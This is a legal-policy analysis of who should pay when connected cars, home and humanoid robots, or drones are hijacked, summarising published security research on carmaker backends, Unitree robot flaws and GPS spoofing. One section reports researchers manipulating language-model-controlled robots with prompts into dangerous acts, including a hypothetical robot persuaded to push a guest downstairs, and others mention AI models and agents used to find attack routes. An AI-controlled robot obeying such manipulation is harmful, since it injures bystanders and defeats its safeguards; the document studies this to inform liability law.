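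The clearest gap in existing law arises when a hacked car hits a pedestrian, the keeper was careful and no defect can be proved. Germany could close it most simply by no longer applying the unauthorised-use exception to remote hijacks. The keeper's insurer would pay the pedestrian and then claim against the carmaker or the maker of the added device if its product was defective. An EU state could probably do this without breaching the Product Liability Directive, since the keeper's liability does not depend on a defect. Careful keepers would pay slightly higher premiums for attacks they could not have prevented, but that seems fairer than leaving the whole loss with one pedestrian.

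## Manufacturer servers that can command a whole fleet

Anyone who gains control of a manufacturer's servers, or can log in to them as any of its customers, may be able to command every machine of that make remotely.

### From the app to the door lock

When a car's owner taps "unlock" in an app, the request usually goes through the carmaker's servers rather than directly to the car. Shah and Curry (2026), in *Hacking Two Automakers*, traced this process in the apps of two carmakers. The app first contacts an identity service, which holds the customer accounts and checks who is logging in. It then exchanges the login for tokens, digital passes that the carmaker's other servers accept. With a token, the app can send the manufacturer backend a request to unlock a particular car. The backend sends the command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit, a small computer with its own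 connection, which passes it to the locks.

The car cannot check who is holding the phone. If an intruder logs in as the owner, the command that reaches the car is technically genuine, so even an excellent gateway inside the car would let it through. The number of machines at risk depends on where the failure is:

| Where the failure is | What an intruder may be able to command |
|---|---|
| One owner's phone or password | That owner's machines |
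| The identity service | The machines of any customer |
| A website for staff or dealers | Any machine that staff can look up |
| The backend's command server | Every connected machine, perhaps all at once |
| The update system | Every machine that accepts the update, including functions that the app doesn't offer |

### What researchers have controlled

The customer's app may be the best-protected way into a manufacturer's servers. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry reports that the MySubaru app's checks worked well when he tested it in November 2024. He and Shah then found an administration website for employees whose password-reset function did not verify who was asking. Through that website, they could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They needed only a car's licence plate, or its owner's surname and postcode, to find it, and they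 could also download a year of its movements. With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her car's account and unlocked the car, and she received no message about either. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after their report.

Kia's weakness was in a dealer website where anyone could register. *Hacking Kia* reports that in June 2024 Curry and four colleagues could use a car's licence plate to take it over in about 30 seconds. On most recent models they could work the locks, horn and lights, start and stop the engine, and locate the car. On some models they could also access a camera, while on many older ones they could get only the location or nothing. The attack worked even without an active subscription to Kia's connected service. Kia took about two months to tell them that it had fixed the flaw.

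In February 2025, the researcher Eaton Zveare made himself a national administrator of another carmaker's dealer software, which more than 1,000 American dealerships used, according to Jalopnik's *White Hat Hacker Exploits Flaw To Unlock Cars And Data*. InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, a summary of his talk, adds that he could reassign a car to a new owner and start it knowing only someone's name.

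Shah and Curry's 2026 report covers two carmakers, unnamed at their own request, that used the same identity software. The software's administration console still accepted the default password, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*. Through the console, the researchers could log in as any customer of the affected systems. They unlocked a test car, started it, stopped the engine and locked it again while the owner stood beside it. The systems served several regions, but Shah and Curry tested the complete attack only on American accounts and cars. Both carmakers fixed the problem within about two hours.

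Shah also found a way into the Australian system of one of these carmakers. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the company had left administrator credentials in an Android app that it gave to every customer. The Australian system was easier to attack than the company's American site, which had a stronger firewall. iTnews says the company fixed the flaw within hours. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reports a two-hour fix only for the American flaw, and says Shah did not say in the post on Australia whether the flaw there has been fixed.

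None of these researchers reported control of steering, brakes or acceleration. The access they gained would be useful to a thief or a stalker. Remotely starting a petrol car in a closed garage could also poison people, although remote-start systems usually switch the engine off after a while.

The security company Kaspersky reported a more dangerous result in 2025, after auditing one carmaker's public services and a contractor's systems. Its researchers gained control of the backend and found that they could send altered software to the cars' telematics units. Through those units, they could reach the cars' internal networks and engine and transmission functions. Kaspersky said an attacker could force a gear change or switch off the engine while the car was moving. It did not name the carmaker, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If the claim is right, limiting the commands available in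 the app gives little protection, because the same servers can replace the car's software.

Household robots have the same weakness. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 others. He could drive them and see and hear through their cameras and microphones. A vacuum is unlikely to injure anyone, but a similar failure at a company that makes robot mowers would let a stranger control thousands of machines with blades.

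### The part an AI model played

Two press reports say Shah used an AI model in the Australian work, but they describe its role differently. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, says Shah tried several approaches by hand and then asked an OpenAI model to examine the identity software's source code. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* says the model was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and that it tried large numbers of possible addresses until it found an unprotected one. Shah and Curry's joint account of the American attack says Shah himself did similar work, testing how the firewall responded to different requests.

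In both press versions, a skilled researcher chose the target and used the model for one difficult step, so neither version would meet Buterin's condition that an AI takes over the equipment. But the case does suggest that finding a chain of weaknesses in a backend may soon take less expertise. Shah told iTnews he was "not sure how many other people would find this chain", and a capable model could increase that number.

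### When every machine fails together

Fleet hijacks are correlated, which means that if an intruder can take over one machine, the others are probably exposed too. As with the 100,000 robots in the earlier example, this leaves the average harm unchanged but makes it vary far more from year to year. Suppose a manufacturer has n machines, each with a probability p of being hijacked in a year, and each hijack does harm h. The standard deviation, which measures this variation, depends on whether the hijacks are independent:

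- If the hijacks are independent, it is h√(np(1−p)).
- If one failure hijacks every machine, it is nh√(p(1−p)), which is √n times as large.

If a manufacturer has a million machines, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of being hijacked, and each hijack does €1,000 of harm, the expected harm is €10 million a year. If the hijacks are independent, the standard deviation is only about €100,000, so the manufacturer can pay for them as a routine expense. If they are fully correlated, the standard deviation is almost €100 million, and a manufacturer that put aside €10 million a year would need a century to save the €1 billion it would owe when every machine was hijacked at once.

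An intruder with access to every machine may cause harm through only some of them. Shah and Curry could have entered any customer's account, but an intruder who wanted to stop a million cars would still have to send a million commands. A backend could limit how many cars one employee can unlock in an hour, or send each update to a small group of cars first and wait before sending it to the rest. These measures could reduce a €1 billion harm to €10 million, though they don't keep an intruder out.

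The only case here in which many machines did act together was an accident. Curry says in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that he and his friends were examining an electric scooter app when all the scooters' horns and headlights came on and stayed on for 15 minutes.

### Why owners are the wrong defendants

A strong password may protect an owner's account from a thief who has bought a list of stolen passwords, but as TecnoAndroid points out, no precaution by the owner can block a flaw that bypasses the login. The Kia owners couldn't protect themselves even by letting their subscriptions lapse.

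Suppose the million machines in the example share one backend server, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a hijack that does €1 billion of harm. Each owner could spend €20 a year on care, but this would do nothing to protect the server. The manufacturer could cut the risk to 0.2 per cent by spending €2 million a year on the server.

| | Yearly cost of care | Expected yearly harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
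| Nobody takes care | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Every owner spends €20 | €20 million | €10 million | €30 million |
| The manufacturer spends €2 million | €2 million | €2 million | €4 million |

The manufacturer's precaution prevents €8 million of expected harm a year, a net gain of €6 million. If owners spent €20 each out of fear of a hijack-liability rule, society would be worse off than with no rule. Sensible owners would spend nothing, but each would still owe an average of €10 a year for a risk they couldn't change.

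Owner liability would probably lead some owners to prefer manufacturers with safer servers, but a buyer is unlikely to choose a car on the basis of €10 a year and has no way to inspect the server. Curry, for example, could not have judged Subaru's security from its app, which was sound.

Making the manufacturer liable works only if its assets are large enough. The precaution cuts the probability of a hijack by 0.8 percentage points, so a manufacturer with assets of A, where A is less than the harm, saves an expected 0.008A a year by taking it. That exceeds the €2 million cost only if A is more than €250 million. A start-up worth €100 million would save €800,000 and might skip the precaution, unless it also feared losing customers or the law required it to insure.

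The time these flaws took to fix is another reason to make the manufacturer liable. Subaru and the two unnamed carmakers fixed their servers within a day, which made every car safer at once. Volkswagen took at least 18 months to fix the ID.4, and owners still had to install the update or visit a workshop.

### Operator liability or product liability

A legislator could leave these cases to product liability. The EU's Product Liability Directive already covers these backends as "related services". A default password on an administration console is a very clear defect, especially since the software supplier's guide recommended removing or protecting the console.

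Other fleet hijacks would be harder to fit into product liability. Curry remarks that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because this is part of the job. If such an employee used ordinary access to unlock cars for thieves, the victims might struggle to prove a defect. The Directive also would not help them if an intruder had defeated good security, or if its ten-year limit had passed.

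The alternative is to treat whoever has the power to command the machines as their operator, and make that operator strictly liable for hijacks through the backend. Victims would then only have to show that the harmful command came through the backend. This fits the reason for liability better, because the manufacturer chooses whether the machine accepts remote commands, which ones it accepts, and how many people can send them. The manufacturer would have a reason to remove remote starting if it is worth less to customers than the risk it creates.

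The main objection is that manufacturers would pay for some attacks they couldn't have prevented. The rule might also lead them to switch off their backends early, which would end updates as well as remote commands. The law could discourage this by keeping manufacturers liable for known flaws they don't fix. To stay outside the Directive, an EU state would have to base the rule on control of the backend rather than on a defect. The state would also have to omit the exception in the European Parliament's 2020 text for backend operators that were also producers, and manufacturers might challenge the omission in court.

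Operator liability seems the better choice for commands and updates sent through a manufacturer's server, while product liability would still cover flaws in the machine itself. A victim could bring either claim but recover the loss only once.

Proof would still depend heavily on the manufacturer. After a hijack, the server's records may show only that the owner's account unlocked the car, and an insurer might suspect the owner of a false theft claim. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers in the 2026 case could also divert the app's notifications away from the owner's phone, and that neither of the 2026 posts says whether the researchers checked for earlier misuse. The manufacturer should have to keep records that an intruder on the login server cannot alter, and give them to victims.

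### Shared suppliers and makers that disappear

Several manufacturers may depend on one supplier's software. The carmakers in the 2026 case both used ForgeRock, which now belongs to Ping Identity, but the default password was their own setup mistake. Making the supplier liable would have punished the company that had warned against that mistake. If the flaw had been in ForgeRock's code, the supplier could best have prevented it, and every manufacturer using that code could have been exposed at once.

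A victim can hardly be expected to work out whether the manufacturer or its supplier is responsible. The victim should therefore be able to claim from the company that commands the machine, which can then recover the money from the supplier under their contract. The supplier may not be able to repay it all. If five carmakers each owed victims €1 billion because of the same flaw, a supplier worth €200 million could repay only 4 per cent of the total. The rule would still give manufacturers a reason to ask how many competitors rely on the same supplier, and to keep the power to send dangerous commands on a separate system.

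A manufacturer may also go bankrupt while its machines are still in use. After the American electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, a leasing company that was buying its remaining cars had to negotiate for access to their software and servers. Whoever takes over such servers should become the operator, because they now control the machines. If nobody takes over, the machines may stop receiving commands, but they may also stop receiving fixes. Victims of an earlier hijack would be ordinary creditors of a company with little left, so operator liability is worth much less to them unless the manufacturer was required to carry insurance while it was solvent.

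A foreign manufacturer may have plenty of money but no assets that courts in the victim's country can seize. Making the importer liable helps if the importer is a substantial business, but the importer of a cheap robot mower may have little more than a warehouse and no access to the server. For machines that could cause serious injury, a country could require proof of insurance or a local guarantor before allowing their sale.

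### When the maker disables the machines

A manufacturer can sometimes disable a machine without anyone breaking in. In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and concluded that Yutong could in theory stop it remotely. Yutong used its access to the battery and power controls for updates and diagnosis.

A manufacturer that stops a bus under a term in the sales contract has not hijacked it, and contract law can deal with any dispute. If the manufacturer's own government, in another country, orders it to stop every bus in Oslo, the order gives the manufacturer no right against the buses' owner. Stopping them would therefore count as a hijack, even though the manufacturer sent the command. Compensation would be a poor remedy because the manufacturer may have to obey its government however much it would owe. A buyer worried about such an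 order needs a bus that keeps running when the manufacturer's connection is cut.

A manufacturer's power to disable its machines can also limit a hijack. If an intruder is driving 1,000 robot mowers into people, the manufacturer should stop them, even if the only way is to stop the whole fleet of a million. But the same command would be dangerous for cars on a motorway, and shutting down a fleet of ambulances could kill patients. A rule that made the manufacturer pay for what the intruder did, but not for harm from the shutdown, would encourage it to stop too many machines. The manufacturer should pay for both, so that it has a reason to build a way to stop only the hijacked machines and to stop them safely.

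## Home and humanoid robots

Robots in homes and workplaces move among people, often with no driver on board and no fence around them. Many carry cameras and microphones, and some use a language model to turn spoken requests into movements. Someone who hijacked a home robot could learn who is in which room and then move the robot. How badly it could hurt someone depends mostly on its weight, its strength and what it can reach.

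### From vacuum to humanoid

A robot of mass m kilograms moving at v metres per second has ½mv² joules of kinetic energy. If it falls over, it releases about mgh joules, where g is 9.8 and h is how far its centre of mass drops, in metres. The table uses round numbers for typical machines, with drops of 40 centimetres for the robot dog and 60 and 80 centimetres for the humanoids.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Energy when moving | Energy released by a fall |
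|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J | Almost none |
| Lawnmower | 12 kg | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 J | Almost none |
| Large robot dog | 60 kg | 3 m/s | 270 J | 235 J |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 1.5 m/s | 39 J | 206 J |
| Full-size humanoid | 70 kg | 1.5 m/s | 79 J | 549 J |

A humanoid would probably do more harm by falling on someone than by walking into them. When the small humanoid falls, it releases about as much energy as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from a metre.

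A machine's energy is a crude guide to the harm it can do. A mower has very little energy but can still cut off a finger, and a robot's arms can crush a hand without moving fast. Reach may matter more than energy or speed. A hijacked vacuum can trip somebody, but a humanoid with good hands could turn on a gas cooker or pick up a knife, so the harm it can do depends partly on what is in the home.

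Robot vacuums are by far the largest group. A researcher who watched one of Shark's server regions for 24 hours saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Humanoids are much rarer, and worldwide shipments in 2025 were probably somewhat above 10,000.

Criminals have already hijacked light home robots. In 2024, they took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, shouted abuse through the speakers and used one to chase a family's dog. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported an injury from a hijacked home or humanoid robot.

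### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells humanoids and robot dogs at prices many laboratories can afford, so researchers have examined its machines more than most robots. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave an intruder within Bluetooth range complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots all used the same secret keys and did not properly check the data they received.

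Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped responding in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future".

The most alarming claim was that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, but the claim was a reasonable inference from the flaw, since an intruder with complete control of one robot could use its Bluetooth radio to attack the next.

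Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, analysed the G1's software and recorded its network traffic. They found that the robot sent data on its battery, joints and running services to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. They warned that it could send sound and video the same way, but their ten-minute recording did not confirm this. Each report was under 5 kilobytes, much too small for video. The paper also gives a rate of about one megabit per second for the main connection, which such small reports cannot explain.

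The researchers then installed an AI agent on the robot and had it look for ways to attack Unitree's own servers. The agent mapped the connections and prepared several attacks, but it did not break into anything. The servers refused an anonymous login, and the researchers held back the other attempts for ethical reasons. A hijacked humanoid could still serve as a base for attacking a building's network from inside, much like a hijacked router.

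The study's overall judgement of the G1 is confusing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call its security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no secrets written into its software, but such secrets are one of their main findings. If they are right about the rest of the industry, other robots may be easier to hijack than Unitree's.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 line. One started over Bluetooth and reached the computer that controls the robot's walking. It depended partly on Unitree's cloud service, which would give any customer the key to somebody else's robot. Laflamme tested whether the attack would spread between robots, but only with two in one room, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports.

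Unitree responded better this time. It fixed the cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. Modern Robotics & A.I. says Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

### How far an infection could spread

Suppose each infected robot infects R others on average before somebody repairs it. If R is below 1, a single infection leads to an average of 1/(1−R) infected robots, including the first. That is 2 robots if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can keep growing until there are no robots left to infect.

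Bluetooth has a short range, so R, the average number of robots that each infected robot infects, must be close to zero for household humanoids on different streets. Fifty humanoids in one warehouse could all become infected within minutes. For now, robot-to-robot infection is therefore mainly a danger in workplaces and laboratories, and a flaw in the manufacturer's servers is a much greater danger to homes. The law should also protect owners whose robots merely passed on an infection, because they are in much the same position as the owner of one router in a botnet.

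### Other manufacturers

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on four-legged robots, compares six major platforms and finds that security varies widely between manufacturers. It also notes that Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs share software and cloud services, so a flaw found in one product may affect others that nobody has tested.

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE warned that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in. Another flaw could let an intruder stop the operator from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix.

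On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Of the 255 records specific to robots, the group found that an attacker could exploit 65.5 per cent over a network without logging in, and judged that 31.8 per cent could seriously affect physical safety. It found evidence of a fix for only about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. These percentages cover only flaws that researchers chose to look for and publish, so legislators cannot infer from them what share of robots is vulnerable. The low rate of repair is more worrying, because attackers can exploit a published flaw while owners have no fix to install.

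### Persuading a robot instead of breaking into it

Researchers have used prompts to make robots controlled by language models perform dangerous acts that the models were supposed to refuse. The robots treated the prompts as instructions, so the researchers did not need to break into any system. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao for the CCC, a German hackers' association, describes how they exploited ordinary flaws in Unitree robots' Bluetooth, radio and cloud connections and also manipulated the robots' AI agent with prompts.

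Whether persuasion counts as a hijack depends on who is in charge of the robot. Suppose a hotel uses a humanoid to carry luggage, and a stranger persuades it to push a guest down the stairs. This is a hijack, because the stranger was free to talk to the robot but had no right to use it as a weapon. If the manager in charge of the robot gave the same order, it would be an ordinary assault. A statute that required the attacker to defeat a password or other security measure would exclude the stranger's case, although the guest's injuries would be the same.

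An accident would be harder to classify if a guest asked for something harmless and the robot misunderstood. That is a malfunction, but it might look the same as a hijack in the robot's records unless they included the conversation, and few guests would want a hotel to record everything they say. Product liability may avoid the problem, because a robot that pushes people downstairs on request is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whatever the speaker meant. A hijack-liability rule could therefore cover deliberate persuasion and leave misunderstandings to product liability.

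### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Cutting the power makes a robot vacuum safe, but a humanoid robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance. Without power it falls, perhaps onto the person who switched it off.

A better emergency stop would make the robot crouch or sit before switching off its motors. This takes a moment and needs a working computer to control the legs. After an attack like Laflamme's, the intruder may control that computer. The manufacturer could add a second, simpler computer with no network connection, which would take over the legs and lower the robot regardless of the main computer's commands. That would make the robot more expensive, and the second computer would need sensors whose readings the intruder could not falsify.

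Someone who cannot get past a robot's arms cannot reach an emergency stop button on its back. A wireless button avoids this problem but gives an intruder another signal to imitate. On the Vision 60, the flaw that let strangers steer the robot also let them trigger its emergency stop, which could be dangerous if the robot was on a staircase above someone.

Older safety standards for industrial robots mostly concern machines that stay put when they lose power. In 2025, experts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) were drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to keep their balance.

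### What the EU will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a machine in the EU. Several of them concern hijacking:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
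- The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks.
- Losing the power supply or network connection must not create a hazard.
- The emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It may trigger protective movements, which would allow a humanoid to crouch first.

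After the 2025 disclosures, a manufacturer could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an attack through a robot's Bluetooth setup. The requirement on power failure looks even harder for a humanoid to meet, since a flat battery could have the same effect as a badly designed emergency stop. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting a requirement, the design must come as close as possible to meeting it.

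The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and be able to keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must be able to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Both logs exist "exclusively" so that manufacturers can show the authorities that they complied. A manufacturer could cite that word to resist an injured person's request for the logs, even though the Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure.

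The separate duty to collect evidence of intervention has no such restriction, so it may help victims more. It would not help much if the intruder used a stolen login or persuaded the robot, because neither method changes the software.

### Who checks the robot

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the Regulation lists two groups of exceptions. Machines in Part A always need an independent assessment, while those in Part B need one only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the official standards (Gowling WLG, *UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026).

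Neither list includes humanoids as a category, but a robot falls under Part A if a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. The assessor then checks only that system. If a conventional program stops the robot on contact, neither a language model that plans its movements nor a badly designed Bluetooth connection puts it in Part A. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a model that stops learning before the robot is sold.

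The standards for meeting these requirements are late. The EU wanted them by 20 January 2026, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, says a negative vote at ISO delayed the revised standard on risk assessment, leaving the 2010 version in use. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard on protection against corruption and malicious interference, finished consultation in February 2026 but was still unpublished in June. Until it is published, a manufacturer has to decide for itself how strong an attack its robot should withstand, and a court has no agreed measure for judging that decision.

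The AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machines. In 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the direct scope of those requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a "two-year limbo". The criticism is partly misplaced, because the same reform postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so workers would have had to wait until then anyway. The real risk is that the Commission writes weaker requirements or misses the deadline.

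### Robots outside the Regulation

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is almost certainly excluded. In its guide to the old directive, the Commission interpreted the exclusion as covering housekeeping machines but not garden machinery, so the Regulation probably covers robot mowers.

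A humanoid robot sold to wash dishes and fold clothes is hard to classify. If it counts as a household appliance, the requirement to withstand malicious attacks would not apply to it, though it would apply to the same type of machine in a factory. The radio rules and the Cyber Resilience Act would still require some network security, but they were not written to make a 70-kilogram machine stop safely. The Commission should decide how to classify these robots before they become common.

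The exclusions also cover machines specially designed for the military or police and those designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A robot dog designed for soldiers would probably be excluded, but an ordinary Go2 would not be excluded just because a police force bought it.

The Regulation doesn't compensate anyone, although, as with the lawnmower, a breach of it may help an injured person to prove a defect.

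### The household as defendant

A household can protect its robot by installing updates, putting it on a separate Wi-Fi network or, most reliably, switching it off. If a family uses a humanoid for two hours a day and disconnects the battery for the other 22, an intruder cannot move it during those 22 hours. A malicious program planted earlier could still run when the family switches the robot back on.

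The other precautions often fail. Owners of Unitree robots had no complete fix to install on the day of the 2025 disclosure. Makris warned that an intruder could secretly disable future updates, so a careful owner might wrongly believe the robot was up to date. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". No court should expect a family to hack its own robot. Households can do even less when the weakness is on the manufacturer's servers, as it was with Shark's vacuums.

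Household liability is also a problem because an indoor robot is most likely to injure the people who live with it. If a hijacked humanoid breaks its owner's arm, a rule that makes the owner pay gives the owner nothing. If it injures the owner's child, the child would have to claim against a parent. The rule would mainly help visitors, cleaners and carers.

A business is a more suitable defendant. It can keep its robots on an isolated network, fence off the area where they work and train someone to stop them. It chooses to put the robots near employees or customers for profit, and usually has insurance or assets.

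### Light robots and heavy robots

A hijacked vacuum can invade a family's privacy and occasionally trip someone, so the harm from one machine is usually small. Hijacking a million vacuums could do a lot of harm in total, but attackers would mostly do this through the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer can prevent such attacks and is more likely than a household to be able to pay for the harm. Its server records may also prove what happened, whereas a Bluetooth attack may leave no useful trace. Existing law covers injuries from defective robots, and the remaining losses are too small to justify making households liable. Light robots therefore don't need their own class if the rule already makes manufacturers liable for hijacks through their servers.

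Heavy robots should be covered, because a single hijacked humanoid or large robot dog could kill someone. The manufacturer can do the most to prevent hijacks, although a business that uses the robot can prevent some attacks and limit the harm from others. A large manufacturer could pay for individual injuries, but a start-up might not survive a hijack of its whole fleet, so start-ups should have to carry insurance. Proof depends on records that the robot may not keep or the manufacturer may not want to release. The main gap in existing law concerns attacks on robots with no provable defect, and it will be wider if home humanoids fall outside the Machinery Regulation.

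In a workplace, the rule should make the business that runs the robot strictly liable and let it recover from the manufacturer if the robot was defective. In a home, the manufacturer should pay, because it can still update and stop the robot remotely. This would extend its liability as an operator from hijacks through its servers to hijacks over Bluetooth. In the EU, this extension is legally riskier than liability for the servers alone, because a court might see it as a stricter form of product liability, which the Directive forbids. The household should pay only if it neglected an update and the conditions suggested for a car's keeper are met.

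The law should define a heavy robot by what it can do, including the force of its arms and the energy of its fall, rather than by whether it looks human. Robot mowers are lighter but belong in the same group because of their blades.

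## Drones and strict liability for damage on the ground

A hijacked drone can injure people who had nothing to do with the flight. Aviation law has dealt with aircraft falling on strangers for about a century, and in some countries the owner pays even if nobody was careless. A legislator should therefore find out how much of that law still applies after a hijack before adding a new rule.

Even a small drone can do serious harm because it can fall from a great height. Ignoring air resistance, a 12-kilogram delivery drone that falls 60 metres hits the ground with about 7,100 joules of energy, roughly 13 times as much as a full-size humanoid robot falling over. A 0.9-kilogram camera drone falling the same distance hits with about 530 joules, nearly as much as the humanoid.

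### Takeover, spoofing and jamming

An attacker can take over a drone's control link, spoof its position signal or jam its signals. A statute should name all three because they give the attacker different amounts of control.

The control link carries radio messages between the drone and the pilot's controller. If the drone does not check who sent a message, an intruder may be able to send it commands. The app on the pilot's phone can be another way in. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre reported 16 flaws in drones made by DJI. They could trigger 14 of them through the pilot's phone and crash a drone mid-flight. They had told DJI about the flaws before publishing.

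A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals that make a drone's receiver calculate a false position, but leaves the drone's software intact. The receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive, and a timing error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 metres. If the receiver wrongly places the drone 50 metres too far east, the autopilot flies it 50 metres west.

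In June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys demonstrated GPS spoofing, with permission, at White Sands in New Mexico. From more than half a kilometre away, they made a small hovering helicopter drone respond as if it were climbing, so it descended until a safety pilot took over. The drone relied heavily on civilian GPS, so the test showed that spoofing was possible but not that it would work on every drone.

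Jamming drowns out a signal with radio noise. A drone that loses its positioning signal may hover, land or drift with the wind, and the person jamming it cannot choose where it goes. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour, and the organisers blamed jamming.

More recent evidence comes mainly from airliners. The airline association IATA reported that losses of GPS signal rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Much of this interference happens near conflict zones, and hills or buildings may shield a low-flying drone from a distant transmitter, so the figure is a weak guide to the risk for delivery drones in a city.

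Takeover and spoofing are hijacks because the attacker steers the drone. Jamming is not a hijack, but it can make a drone fall and injure someone on the ground just as badly. A rule for drones should therefore cover deliberate interference with control or navigation signals, whether or not the attacker gains control.

### Why the owner pays

People on the ground get no benefit from most flights overhead and can do little to protect themselves. The usual German explanation for treating aircraft more strictly than cars is that people on the ground are less involved in air traffic than pedestrians are in road traffic. Germany's rule for aircraft dates from 1922, according to Theissen and Pogrzeba. Governments have often capped strict liability. The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952) aimed to compensate people on the ground but limited operators' liability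 to avoid hindering international air transport.

Britain does not cap liability for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Under the *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), a victim only has to show that an aircraft in flight, taking off or landing, or something falling from it, caused material loss or damage. The owner is then liable as if the owner's "wilful act, neglect, or default" had caused it, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. If the owner has hired out the aircraft for more than 14 days without supplying a crew, the hirer is liable instead.

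Section 76 has no exception for unmanned aircraft or for hijacks, so the owner seems to remain liable under all three kinds of interference. An owner who is liable only under this section can claim the money back from anyone else who is legally responsible, but this right is worth little if nobody can find the spoofer.

Germany's Air Traffic Act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, also makes the keeper strictly liable, without the force majeure defence that car keepers have. But section 33 has the same exception for unauthorised use as the law on cars. The keeper is not liable for such use unless their own fault made it possible, for example because they left a default password on the controller.

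An intruder who takes over the control link is probably "using" the drone. A spoofer steers it without operating it, so a court could decide either way. It is hard to argue that a jammer uses it. A victim may therefore have the best claim against a careful keeper when the attacker had the least control, which makes little sense as policy.

Most American states require proof of negligence. Many adopted strict liability from a 1922 model law but later abandoned it, although a few, including New Jersey, still have it. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), Washington's supreme court chose negligence for ordinary ground damage. Canadian victims also have to prove negligence or fault, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Review of the Draft Unlawful Interference Convention and Draft General Risks Convention* (2009). Where victims must prove negligence or fault, a delivery firm that used a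 normal receiver on a sensible route would probably owe nothing after a spoofing attack.

### Compulsory insurance

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires aircraft operators to insure against claims from people on the ground. The insured risks must include hijacking, sabotage and terrorism. The minimum cover depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass and is set in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies. The examples here assume 1 SDR is worth €1.20.

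| Aircraft | Minimum cover for people on the ground |
|---|---|
| Model aircraft under 20 kg | None under the Regulation |
| Other non-commercial aircraft under 500 kg | 750,000 SDR (€900,000), but war and terrorism cover is not required |
| Commercial aircraft under 500 kg | 750,000 SDR, including war and terrorism |
| Aircraft of 500,000 kg or more | 700 million SDR |

The Regulation doesn't define "model aircraft", but a delivery firm could hardly argue that its working drones are models. The Regulation's definition of mass is also hard to apply to small drones, because it refers to a certificate of airworthiness, which they generally lack.

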